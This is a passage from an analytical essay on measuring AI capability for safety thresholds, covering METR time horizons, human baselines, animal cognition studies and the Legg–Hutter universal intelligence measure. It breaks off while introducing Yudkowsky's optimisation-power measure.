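Biology trials cover one hazard at a time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more general comparison with humans called the time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

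A simple curve shows how this works. Let t be the time a task takes a person and h the model's horizon:

success = 1/(1 + t/h).

With h = 8 hours, the formula gives a success rate of 50% on eight-hour tasks, 1/(1 + 0.25) or 80% on two-hour tasks, and 1/(1 + 4) or 20% on 32-hour tasks. The formula is the same as the psychologists' ability curve, with ability equal to the logarithm of h and difficulty equal to the logarithm of t. Real models' curves may be steeper or shallower.

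The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish in minutes. A model with an eight-hour horizon is not reliable on a day's work, since it fails half the time. On this curve it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes. An employer would care about this unreliability, but an attacker who can recognise success and try again might not. The model would succeed at a 32-hour task about 20% of the time, so if the attempts were independent, ten tries would produce at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10).

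On 20 November 2026, METR published new time horizons, which measure the tasks a model can finish by how long they take a person, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year.

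According to the report's full title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Many of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR therefore added tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

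METR is careful about what it concludes from its tests. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In its September assessment of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it was gathering evidence about AI research ability, not checking whether the model complied with any particular threshold.

### Why developers and lawmakers use human comparisons

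Human thresholds are useful because researchers can test them and may get an unwelcome result. Before the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high. Forecasts based on a vaguer standard, such as "advanced biological capability", would have been much harder to prove wrong.

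Thresholds set by human performance also start from a known threat. If a shortage of specialists keeps a certain weapon out of reach, an evaluator knows which people to compare the model with and which parts of their work to test. How such an ability would lead to actual harm needs separate analysis, but a threshold based on the missing specialists identifies at least one of the steps.

Policymakers can understand the comparison too. A minister who has never seen a benchmark knows what "as much help as a world-leading specialist" means. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This shows that lawmakers found the frameworks usable, but not that the human comparisons were the reason.

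A threshold that is testable in principle is less useful if the company decides for itself whether its model has reached it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's new "tracked" capability levels but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This problem comes from how companies apply thresholds, so it would also affect thresholds that don't refer to human performance.

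### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

A deeper problem is that tasks hard for people may be easy for machines, and vice versa. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the shape of the curve from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

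On Fithian's curve, the safety margin between a 3-minute horizon and a 30-minute one is much thinner than it looks, so a developer that considers 30 minutes dangerous might be too comfortable with a model at 3 minutes.

Measuring AI by how long tasks take humans can also make a system look more capable than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that a horizon from tidy software tasks is a poor guide to messier jobs, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because the comparison involves extrapolations and different kinds of work.

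The best reply is to compare human performance on tasks closely related to the hazard. A company worried about weapons can test beginners on relevant laboratory work with and without the model, and then it doesn't have to assume that a week of programming is as hard as a week of biology. Fithian suggests reading time horizons alongside plots that show how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI, rather than dropping them.

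But close comparisons cover only the hazards that someone has thought of. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific threats that are, among other things, plausible and measurable. A broad indicator such as the time horizon can prompt a developer to look for other hazards, though it is less closely connected to any particular harm.

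### Small and expensive baselines

Human data are slow and laborious to collect. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. The results appeared six months after the last session, by which time developers had released newer models.

METR's baselines are also thin. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR times each task using only the people who succeeded at it, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

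Defenders can point out that the trend is much more certain than the level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. A developer could allow for it by acting four months early. ErnestScribbler does identify one bias that could affect the trend, since METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. Testing for this would require data that METR hasn't released.

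Developers can also decide in advance how to treat a model when they are unsure whether it has a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A company that acts when it can't rule out a capability needs less precise data on human performance than one that waits for proof.

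### When there is nobody to compare with

Some baselines can't be obtained at any price. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI research requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, and there is no control group of researchers still working without it. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. In September it found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR then estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have triggered the threshold.

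The two sides may be measuring different things. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in what AI can do, and the company warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double that progress. Still, informed people can look at the same company in the same month and disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, which is a poor sign for the threshold.

Tasks that no person can do raise a similar problem. METR's set already includes some tasks that none of its human testers completed, so METR has to estimate how long a person would need. Such an estimate may be reasonable for a task that would take a good engineer three months, but it means little for one that no engineer would ever finish.

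Evaluators can extend the comparison by using a team or a whole company as the baseline. They can also expect some warning, because a system that outdoes everyone at a task will usually have matched ordinary specialists at an easier version first. That holds only if the version that is easier for people is also easier for machines, and Fithian's flat stretch shows that people's sense of difficulty is not always a guide. Where neither approach works, an evaluator can still check whether the system succeeds at a task, such as breaking into a secure test network, even if no person could do it. The evaluator then has to judge the danger from what a successful attack would do, without a human score to set the limit.

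## The case from animal minds against a human checklist

Psychologists who study animals often have to judge an ability without a human result to guide them. A crow has no hands and a cuttlefish can't follow spoken instructions, yet researchers have found ways to watch both of them solve problems. Their findings support an argument against using a checklist of human mental abilities to decide whether an AI system is dangerous:

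1. Flexible problem solving has evolved in animals with very different nervous systems.
2. So it doesn't require the human arrangement of abilities.
3. So a system's lack of human-like abilities is only weak evidence that it lacks competence.
4. So a human checklist can miss capability.

"Flexible" here means the animal can cope with a problem that instinct and past rewards haven't already prepared it for. The argument is only about low scores on the checklist, so someone can accept all of it and still worry about a system that has every ability listed.

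### Crows, ravens and parrots

Early research on animal minds focused on primates because scientists were looking for the roots of human intelligence, as Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Development of cognition in corvids*. Birds seemed unlikely to be capable of higher thinking. They lack a neocortex, the sheet of brain tissue in mammals, usually with six layers, that anatomists long assumed higher thinking depended on. Their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and the brains of crows and parrots weigh roughly 5 to 20 grams, compared with 275 to 500 grams for apes.

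*Cognition without Cortex* (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016) reviewed experiments on parrots and corvids, the crow family, and concluded that these birds match primates in cognition. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and can plan which food to hide where for the next morning. Ravens distinguish between rivals that know where food is hidden and rivals that don't. Several species, including New Caledonian crows and rooks, make or use tools, according to *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*.

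*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (2017) raises the doubt that each species in such results may have only one specialised talent, since researchers tested jays on hiding food and New Caledonian crows on using tools, which these birds already do in the wild. Güntürkün and Bugnyar answer that corvids and parrots also do well on tasks unrelated to their natural habits. Goffin's cockatoos, for example, have worked out the right answer on a touchscreen by ruling out the wrong one.

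Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They adapted a set of tests that other researchers had designed for primates so that ravens could choose with their beaks. Eight hand-raised ravens did nine physical tasks, such as comparing quantities and picking the tool that works, and six social ones, such as following a person's gaze. The researchers tested them at four, eight, 12 and 16 months of age, though one bird dropped out early. The young ravens' results were very similar to those of adult chimpanzees and orangutans for quantities, cause and effect, learning from others, communication and "theory of mind", which is working out what others see, want or know. The researchers did not report this similarity for the spatial tasks, such as tracking food as it moves between hiding places.

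Eight birds from one aviary are a small sample. Pika and colleagues also warn that some tasks test only a precursor of the ability they are named after, since following a gaze is much simpler than understanding a mind. Even so, the range of tasks makes it hard to attribute the ravens' results to a single talent for hiding food.

### Cuttlefish and bumblebees

Cuttlefish are molluscs, much more distantly related to us than birds are. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell et al., 2021) reports a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one marshmallow now or two later. Each cuttlefish saw a piece of prawn that it could eat at once and a live shrimp, its favourite food, that it could have only if it left the prawn alone. The delay started at ten seconds and rose in steps of ten. All six animals waited for the shrimp, and their limits ranged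 from 50 to 130 seconds. Those that waited longest also learned faster which of two coloured markers meant food, and adjusted faster when the experimenters swapped the markers.

The correlation comes from six cuttlefish, and two others refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*, so it is weak evidence about how cuttlefish minds are organised. The evidence that cuttlefish wait for better food is stronger. Their patience is surprising because biologists usually explain self-control by long lives and social bonds, and cuttlefish live for about two years and aren't social. Schnell suggests in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows* that they evolved patience because they hide motionless for long periods and feed in short bursts.

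Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a puzzle box with sugar solution under a lid. To reach the solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward of its own, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 hours in total and a third for 72 hours, and no bee opened one.

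The experimenters then trained a few bees as demonstrators, which took about two days per bee. They had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab, because otherwise the bees ignored it and kept pushing the red one. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to 13 hours. Five of them learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the blue tab. Many researchers had thought that only humans could learn from others something they couldn't have discovered by trial and error.

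Five of the 15 bees learned a two-step procedure that has no counterpart in nature, using brains very different from a human's, although none of them invented it. In an earlier experiment by Loukola and colleagues (2017), bumblebees learned to roll a ball for a reward and improved on their demonstrator's method.

### Does a slime mould think?

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no nervous system. In its mobile stage it is one large cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. Nakagaki and colleagues (2000), in *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, put it in a maze with food at two points and found that it connected them by the shortest route. On the day the paper came out, NPR's *Slime Mould Smarts* (2000) reported that specialists considered the result not at all remarkable.

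A year later, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) described how it happens. The cell first fills the whole maze. The parts in dead ends then shrink, and competing tubes disappear until only the shortest remains. A simple mechanism based on interacting rhythms within the cell may explain this.

*Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) nevertheless treats the slime mould's behaviour as cognition, and reviews evidence that the organism also learns, remembers and makes decisions. The dispute is partly about what "cognition" means. The slime mould has cognition if the word covers any process that senses conditions and responds to them usefully. But if cognition means coping with unfamiliar kinds of problem, the maze is poor evidence, because one physical process solves every maze, much as water flows mostly along the shortest route through a maze without being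 considered to think.

The birds are enough to support the first premise, which is easier to defend without the slime mould. The maze result still shows that a system can reach a good solution without anything we'd recognise as a mind, and someone worried about harm may care more about the solution than about the mind.

### From different brains to different abilities

The first premise gives the second weaker support than it seems to. Ravens reason without a neocortex, which shows that reasoning doesn't require one, but not that abilities can come in a different arrangement. The more closely ravens' abilities match those of apes, the weaker the evidence they provide against a checklist, because a checklist scores abilities regardless of the brain behind them. A raven with an ape's abilities would get the same score as an ape.

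The bird research also gives some support to defenders of a human checklist. Güntürkün and Bugnyar found that bird and mammal brains, though they look very different, both have a region that handles planning and working memory, and similar patterns of long-range wiring. The two regions lie at opposite ends of the brain and probably evolved separately. They conclude that there seem to be "only limited degrees of freedom" in building a brain for complex thought. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2023) proposes four features that such thought may require, including a flexible neural basis for working memory. If this is right, a checklist should include working memory, and a score of zero on it would be informative.

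It's unclear whether this constraint applies to machines. Birds and mammals inherited the same basic cell types from a common ancestor, which Güntürkün and Bugnyar think may partly explain the resemblance. A language model has no such ancestor, though it learns from human writing.

Animals whose strengths differ from each other's provide better support for the second premise. Güntürkün and Bugnyar collected results from exchange tests, in which an animal holds on to a piece of food to trade it for something better or a larger amount.

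| Animal | Longest wait for better food | Longest wait for more food |
|---|---|---|
| Carrion crows and ravens | 3 to 6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Goffin's cockatoos | 1.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Capuchin monkeys | 40 seconds | Usually 20 seconds |
| Macaques and chimpanzees | Not listed | 3 to 4 minutes |

An evaluator would conclude that crows have almost no self-control if the reward for waiting was only more food, but would rank them alongside chimpanzees if the reward was better food. A human checklist treats self-control as one ability, but in crows it seems to be at least two abilities.

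The human mix of abilities looks just as particular when compared with that of other apes. Pika and colleagues describe a study by Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the original set of primate tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on physical problems, but the children did far better on social ones. If human minds were just ape minds with every ability increased, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children already have specialised skills for learning from other people and sharing knowledge with them.

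A chimpanzee's low score on social tasks is a poor guide to how well it can find hidden food. This supports the second premise by showing that abilities that go together in people can vary independently in other minds. It leaves open how independent they are and whether some general factor still links them.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Animal researchers learned from a horse, Clever Hans, to distrust impressive performances. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tell the time and name the composer of a piece of music by tapping a hoof, but he was watching the questioner's face for small changes of expression that showed him when to stop. He could answer even when his trainer was away, and in 1904 experts in Germany concluded that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien"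 Intelligences)*, a write-up of a lecture at a 2025 AI conference, recounts that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

People usually tell this story as a warning against seeing abilities that aren't there, but Mitchell draws attention to the ability Hans did have. He read faces so well that Pfungst couldn't fool him even by trying to suppress the cues. An examiner with a list of school subjects would have given Hans a high mark for arithmetic before Pfungst's experiments and zero afterwards. Reading faces wasn't on the list, so the examiner would have missed that talent both times.

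Researchers responded to such cases by adopting Morgan's canon, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed in the 1890s, before the Hans case. Under this rule, they should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. The rule protects against overestimating an animal's mind but does nothing to prevent underestimating it.

For years, researchers thought that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects, because dogs often failed a test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist. In this test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. The dog then has to find the treat. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, explain that the dogs were following the container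 instead of the treat. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

A species-fair test is designed to remove such obstacles, so that an animal fails only if it lacks the ability being tested. The conditions must be fair to people too. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered the positions of numerals flashed briefly on a screen better than university students did, but Ayumu had practised for much longer than the students. When Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave people extensive practice, they performed as well as Ayumu. Much of the gap that had looked like evidence of superhuman memory in chimpanzees came from training.

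The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake, in which researchers define an ability by how people do it and also exaggerate how well people do it. For example, someone might deny that a jay plans for breakfast because it doesn't vividly imagine the next morning. No animal could meet that standard, and people often don't meet it either when they buy bread for breakfast.

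### How much a failed test shows

The third premise depends on how often a capable system would fail the test anyway. Suppose that half of a group of systems have some ability, and that 90% of those without it fail the test. Then after a failure,

P(has the ability | fails) = f / (f + 0.9),

where f is the share of capable systems that fail. If f is 5%, as it might be for people taking a test designed for people, a failure lowers the chance that the system has the ability from 50% to about 5%. If f is 60%, because something like the dogs' container gets in the way, the chance falls only to 40%.

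So low scores are weak evidence when the evaluator doesn't know whether the test suits the system, and they get stronger as the evaluator finds and removes obstacles. The third premise therefore supports better testing as much as it counts against checklists.

### Unfair tests of language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI. They distinguish competence (a system's capacity to meet a standard under fair conditions) from performance (how it actually does). A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Researchers who study people watch for both mismatches. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models readily infer a lack of competence from a failure but don't infer competence from a success.

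Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for ignoring the possibility that a failure was caused by something other than missing competence. Their example is subject-verb agreement. In "The keys that the man by the doors is holding are rusty", "are" has to agree with "keys". Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2024) put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of nesting than the people had faced.

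A model's input format can also interfere with its performance. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. Voudouris and colleagues note that this makes a sum like 100,100,100 + 999,999 awkward, and that models do much better when the software splits numbers into tokens from right to left. A network may also learn a general method for a type of arithmetic but still give wrong answers because particular cases it has memorised override the method.

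Researchers don't always agree on what counts as an obstacle. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that early GPT models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in a different order. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which those models did badly without software. A safety evaluator can avoid the dispute by testing the model with that software, since an attacker would have it too.

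### Unfamiliar methods

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model's success doesn't show real competence if the model uses a different method from people. A model can add if its procedure works for any two numbers, even if no human uses that procedure.

How a system succeeds still matters when it determines where the system will fail. Image-recognition networks can identify objects more accurately than people, but changes too small for a person to see can make them fail completely, because they rely mostly on texture and other surface features. In 2025, Mitchell's group found a milder case when it tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on simple puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. When the models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with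 about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules depended on the arbitrary numbers that represented the colours.

Those results justify checking whether a success carries over to new variations of the problem, as Mitchell recommends, but not dismissing it because the method looks strange. A program that can break into only ordinary networks can still attack all of them.

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, challenges a stricter version of Morgan's caution. Some critics of AI testing hold that behaviour is no evidence of a general ability unless there is already a theoretical reason to think the system has it, such as the right kind of internal representation. Rushing argues that this view absurdly implies that failing a test is evidence that the system has the feature these critics require.

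An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the feature, and that a model with the feature has a 50% chance of being able to deceive people, while a model without it can't. The overall chance that the model can deceive is then 25%. Suppose also that for a model with the feature, passing a deception test would raise the chance from 50% to 80%. Under the critics' rule, a pass mustn't change the overall chance while we don't know whether the model has the feature. For the overall chance to stay at 25%, the chance that the model has the feature must drop to about 31%, since 80% of 31% is about 25%. Passing therefore makes the feature less likely, so failing makes it more likely.

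The critics' worry is still reasonable, since people often see minds where there are none, but it matters less in a safety test, which can tolerate some false alarms.

### People as a starting point

A natural objection to these claims of bias is that it is hard to see what besides the human mind could serve as the standard. Humans are the only undisputed example of minds that think with language, and language models learn from human writing.

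Millière and Rathkopf agree that research presumably has to start with human abilities, but they object to treating those abilities as requirements. They call human abilities "investigative kinds", a phrase from the philosopher Alexandria Boyle, meaning that researchers use them to decide what to look for at the start. A researcher might look for memory in a model, find something that stores information in an unfamiliar way, and revise the idea of memory to fit. After many such revisions, the list of abilities might look quite different from the one for people. They also want researchers to test whether a model has a given competence rather than rule machines out by definition, for instance by requiring a biological brain.

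This is a sensible answer, and it leaves a large role for the checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains or Google DeepMind's ten faculties could serve as the starting list. The remaining disagreement is about what to conclude when a system lacks a listed ability. An evaluator who treats the list as a starting point would then look for another way the system might do the same job, while one who treats every item as a requirement would stop looking.

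### From missed abilities to missed hazards

The fourth premise is that a checklist can miss a capability. The animal evidence doesn't show whether it would miss a dangerous one, which is what matters for a definition of danger.

Animals' flexibility often stays within narrow limits. Cuttlefish patience probably evolved for hunting, and bumblebees wouldn't touch the blue tab until someone put sugar under it. Apes save tools they will need later, yet chimpanzees failed to plan ahead in an experiment that involved exchanging objects. These limits don't justify the checklist, since the flaw-finder, the imaginary system that can only find security holes, has a narrower range of abilities than any bee and is still dangerous. But opening a box for sugar is much easier than running a months-long attack on a power company, so flexibility in small problems doesn't show that a mind with an unfamiliar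 profile could manage large ones.

A defender of the checklist can add that no crow, cuttlefish or bee has threatened civilisation. The only species that could do so has the human profile. Herrmann and colleagues' results suggest that social learning sets humans apart, since children were ahead of apes mainly in the skills that let people learn from each other. Bridges and colleagues point out that nobody could split the atom without centuries of other people's knowledge. Perhaps problem solving becomes dangerous on a large scale only when combined with those social skills.

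That is a fair point about animals, but it applies poorly to AI. Unlike a crow, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with much of what people needed their social skills to accumulate. Human users can also supply whatever it lacks, as the experimenters did for the bees when they trained the demonstrators. The harmlessness of crows is therefore weak evidence that an AI with similarly uneven abilities and access to human knowledge would be harmless.

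These experiments are also limited because people designed them all. They chose tasks they recognised as intelligent, such as planning, resisting temptation and getting through a maze, and then looked for animals that could do them. They mostly found abilities that people already knew about. Supporting the argument would take an important ability that isn't on anyone's list, and experiments built around human abilities are poorly suited to finding one. Pfungst discovered Hans's face-reading only because he was trying to explain the horse's apparent arithmetic. There may be few such discoveries because these abilities are rare, or because few people have looked for them.

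The remaining argument still shows that an AI system can be dangerous without meeting every item on a human checklist. Requiring every item assumes that serious problem solving always comes with the other human abilities, and animals show that it can occur without some of them. A regulator therefore can't clear a system just because it scores zero for long-term memory or social understanding. But the argument shows only that a checklist could miss a hazard. To show that one is missing hazards now, someone would have to find real AI systems that score poorly on human abilities and can still do severe harm.

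## The case for measures of general ability that name no species

A list of human abilities may miss what other kinds of mind are good at, so a developer might look for a measure that mentions no species. It would apply in the same way to a person, a crow and a language model, and a regulator could set a limit on it, much as engineers do with voltage.

An IQ score can't measure general ability without reference to a species, because it only gives a person's position within a population. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and that the population of machines changes as technology advances. They wanted an absolute scale, on which a system's score wouldn't depend on how others performed.

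### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for common features, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory, which the definition doesn't mention. They allow that other abilities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect.

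In their mathematical version of this, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward serves the same purpose as food in experiments with animals, which can't follow instructions. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward when it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

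An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
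- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Designers of intelligence tests count 10 as correct because they expect people to prefer the simpler rule.

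Legg and Hutter's measure covers the whole range from an agent that acts at random to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. It ignores how an agent works inside, so an impossibly large table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it got good results. Its definition doesn't place people near the top, and Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

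*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. By contrast, Hernández-Orallo (2016) argues in *AI Evaluation* that real problems come from physical laws and living creatures, so completely random ones should be less likely. This is a good reason to give more weight to environments with some regularity, but it doesn't show that each extra bit of complexity should halve the weight.

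### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. For example, suppose there are only two environments, with complexities invented for illustration. On the first reference machine, environment 1 has a complexity of 1 bit and environment 2 has a complexity of 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. On the second machine, the complexities are reversed, and so are the weights.

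| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.0125 = 0.4625 | 0.1125 + 0.05 = 0.1625 |
| Agent Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 | 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 |

X scores higher on the first machine and Y on the second, although neither agent has changed. A regulator with a threshold of 0.4 would restrict only X if it used the first machine and only Y if it used the second.

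Mathematicians usually worry less about the choice of machine. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a file of a million bits. But in universal intelligence the shortest programs contribute most of the score, and for them a few bits can matter a great deal, as in the ranking above, which two bits were enough to reverse.

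Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be without that restriction. In one of their examples, an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight, which has about the same effect as adding ten bits to the complexity of every other environment. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

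Leike and Hutter also proved, more generally, that AIXI gets the top score on its own reference machine but can score close to zero on another, where other agents score close to one. And for any strategy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the maximum score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural one. Müller (2010) tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. If the rule is that the machine must be easy to translate into some standard machine, someone still has to choose the standard. In practice, a committee could pick an ordinary machine and publish it, and Legg and Hutter found that the ranking of their simple example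 agents wasn't very sensitive to which natural machine was used. The proofs are more worrying if a company can pick the machine after seeing how its own model performs.

Measures of prediction are more robust to the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when a system only has to predict a sequence, changing the machine alters the number of errors by no more than a constant. A system that predicts wrongly then sees the right answer and can correct itself, but an agent that never tries an action doesn't find out where it would have led, so a bad starting assumption can last forever.

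### Twenty people and a simple program

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only "asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value without reaching it. Legg and Hutter suggested a practical test that would generate environments at random, run the agent in each and weight the results by program length.

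Hernández-Orallo had already developed a usable test related to the measure, the C-Test. Each question gives a sequence of letters with one item missing and is graded by a version of complexity that a computer can calculate because it also counts running time. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x interleaves two patterns, so it has a complexity of 12, and it continues with g. However, relatively simple programs can do well on such questions, which is a problem for a test meant to detect general ability.

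In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried an interactive test on people and a machine. The player moves around a network of three to nine cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move around it in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively in the cells they visit. The player has to work out which character is Good and follow it. Scores run from −1 to 1, and moving at random scores 0 on average.

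The human players were 20 PhD students and staff from a university department. The machine player was Q-learning, a standard program that estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. Both did seven exercises per test, with 350 moves in total. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.506). Both did worse when the patterns were more complex.

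The comparison somewhat favoured the program, since the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to find one that suited these environments. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They thought that weighting by simplicity produces too many very simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction. They wanted future tests to include more environments that reward social skills and building on earlier knowledge.

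This reaction is sensible, but it shows how hard it is to leave people out. The test treated both players alike. The researchers doubted it because its result conflicted with what they already believed about people and Q-learning, so human ability became the standard for judging the test.

### Measuring control over outcomes

Some measures skip intelligence and describe how much a system can control what happens. This seems closer to danger. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from 2008. It takes all the outcomes that could have happened and asks how many the system would have liked at least as much as the one it got:

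optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

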